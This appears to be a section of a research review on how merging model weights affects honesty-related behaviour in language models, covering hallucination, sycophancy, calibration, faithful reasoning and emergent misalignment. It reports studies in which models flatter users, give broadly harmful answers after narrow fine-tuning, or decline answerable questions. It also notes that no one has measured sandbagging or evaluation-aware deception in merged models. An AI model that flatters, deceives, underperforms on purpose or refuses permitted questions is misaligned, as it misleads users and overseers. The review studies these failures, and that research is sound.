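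*MergeHEIR* (2026) treats hallucination in merged vision-language models as a side effect of merging. Its correction lowered the hallucination rate on an image-description benchmark in all 24 combinations of three model configurations and eight merging methods. Average scores on the donor models' skills fell by about 0.3 points in two of the configurations. The method uses null-space projection to protect those skills from the correction, so the results do not show that projection can protect truthfulness from a capability vector.

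### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when the user is wrong. It is closer to dishonesty than hallucination is, because a sycophantic model may abandon an answer it would otherwise have given.

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports a small merging experiment on sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned selected attention heads of a model to reduce sycophancy, and separately fine-tuned 64 heads related to mathematics. They then averaged the two sets of weight changes and added the result to the original model. Accuracy on grade-school math was 33.9 percent for the original model, 43.5 percent for the math model and 40.4 percent for the merged model, so the merged model kept about two thirds of the gain. It also did better on both sycophancy measures than the model trained only to reduce sycophancy.

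This is the most encouraging result here for adding a skill without losing an honesty-related behavior. But it comes from a single preliminary experiment that doesn't relate the outcome to the cosine between the updates. The anti-sycophancy training was also one of the two donors, so the experiment doesn't show how a math vector affects an aligned base that already resists sycophancy.

It may be possible to find directions to protect. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traced sycophancy to the leading singular directions of one weight matrix in 10 of 11 open models. Shrinking the strongest direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying it increased sycophancy. As with refusal, though, a donor may also be able to change the behavior through other directions.

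### Calibration

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is best. Calibration is also different from honesty, but an overconfident model misinforms users about how far they can rely on it.

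*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also measures calibration in its mixtures of chat and pretrained models. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. Higher scores are better in the last three columns, which include the toxicity test ToxiGen.

| Weight on the chat model | Calibration error | Knowledge (%) | Instruction following (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 0.024 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
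| 0.5 | 0.265 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 0.533 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An equal mixture of pretrained and chat weights halved the chat model's calibration error and was more accurate than either model, but its toxicity score was no better than the pretrained model's. Even 10 percent pretrained weights worsened the ToxiGen score by 28 points. This tradeoff between two properties people want from an aligned model involved only one task vector, so the angle between task vectors played no part.

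A model merged for capability might also become better calibrated while refusing less if the merge dilutes the base's safety training, as in the example with an expert that started from the pretrained model. This is an inference, since the experiment had no capability donor.

Calibrated donors can also be harder to merge. Yoshida and colleagues trained CLIP models with label smoothing, which teaches a model to be less certain of its answers. At the strength used in their main tests, smoothing made the models underconfident, and the accuracy of a task-arithmetic merge fell from 70.4 to 51.0 percent. Milder smoothing gave well-calibrated models, but they still merged worse than overconfident ones. The researchers therefore suggest merging overconfident donors and then recalibrating the merged model.

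Recalibration may not correct all of a model's error. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained to be sycophantic needed a larger correction than the comparison models and still had a systematic error afterwards, relative to a model with neutral fine-tuning.

### Faithful reasoning

Another behavior related to honesty is faithful reasoning, meaning that the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reaches its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merged LoRA adapters trained to improve different measures of it. Two of the measures are based on cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with meaningless symbols, which should lower the model's support for its original answer if it uses the reasoning. A third is based on rewording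 the reasoning, which should leave that support unchanged.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters for the first two measures merged very well. The drop after cutting the reasoning short was 0.12 for the original model, 0.15 and 0.17 for the two adapters, and 0.38 for their merge. This was the best merge, yet its two task vectors were moderately similar, while most in this literature are nearly orthogonal. Similar vectors add up to a longer vector than orthogonal ones do, so some of the gain may come from a larger update in a shared direction.

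Rewording the reasoning had the opposite result. In all 18 merges, across three models, it changed the merged model's support for its answer more than it changed the original model's. The merged models seem to have become more sensitive to the text of their reasoning, including differences that should not matter. So an improvement on one measure of faithfulness does not imply an improvement on the others.

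### Broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studies this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The final task vectors of three misaligned models pointed less toward broadly harmful answers than a single training step on harmless chat did, so the measurements give little support for treating low cosines as a sign of safety.

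The study also projected a small subspace out of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. This lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect, with 26.6 percent misaligned answers compared with 26.7. Three attempts to edit the finished weights also failed. Projection methods for merging edit finished weights too, so a subspace that controls a behavior in activations may not be useful to them. These results come from one model, and the edits were not tests of a capability merge.

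### Behaviors without a measurement

There is much less evidence on honesty than on refusal. SkillSafe-Bench alone tested refusal in 120 merges on aligned bases, while the closest experiment to an honesty test with a capability donor is the small one on sycophancy. No published study appears to merge a capability vector into an aligned base and then check, as the MASK benchmark does, whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One merging experiment tested harm recognition directly, but it used a single pair of donors in a one-billion-parameter model, and neither donor was a capability vector.

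Researchers also seem to have published no measurements of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), strategic deception or behaving differently during evaluations in merged models, although tests for them exist. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) applied such tests to fine-tuned models and found that making 1 percent of the training data misaligned lowered the honesty of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 25 percent. With 5 percent misaligned data, the model's score on a general knowledge test rose from 64.5 to 69.7. A donor model trained on slightly contaminated data could therefore score higher on capability tests and still make the merged model less honest.

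Admission of ignorance is another gap, and it is easy to measure badly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to decline questions they can't answer did so more often, but also attempted fewer answerable ones. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 57.9 to 24.5 percent. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) found that this kind of training caused almost no loss of general helpfulness, so the harm may be limited to factual questions. Merging with a knowledge donor could have the reverse effect, producing more correct answers and more confident guesses. Measuring this would require separate scores for questions the model can and can't answer, before and after the merge.
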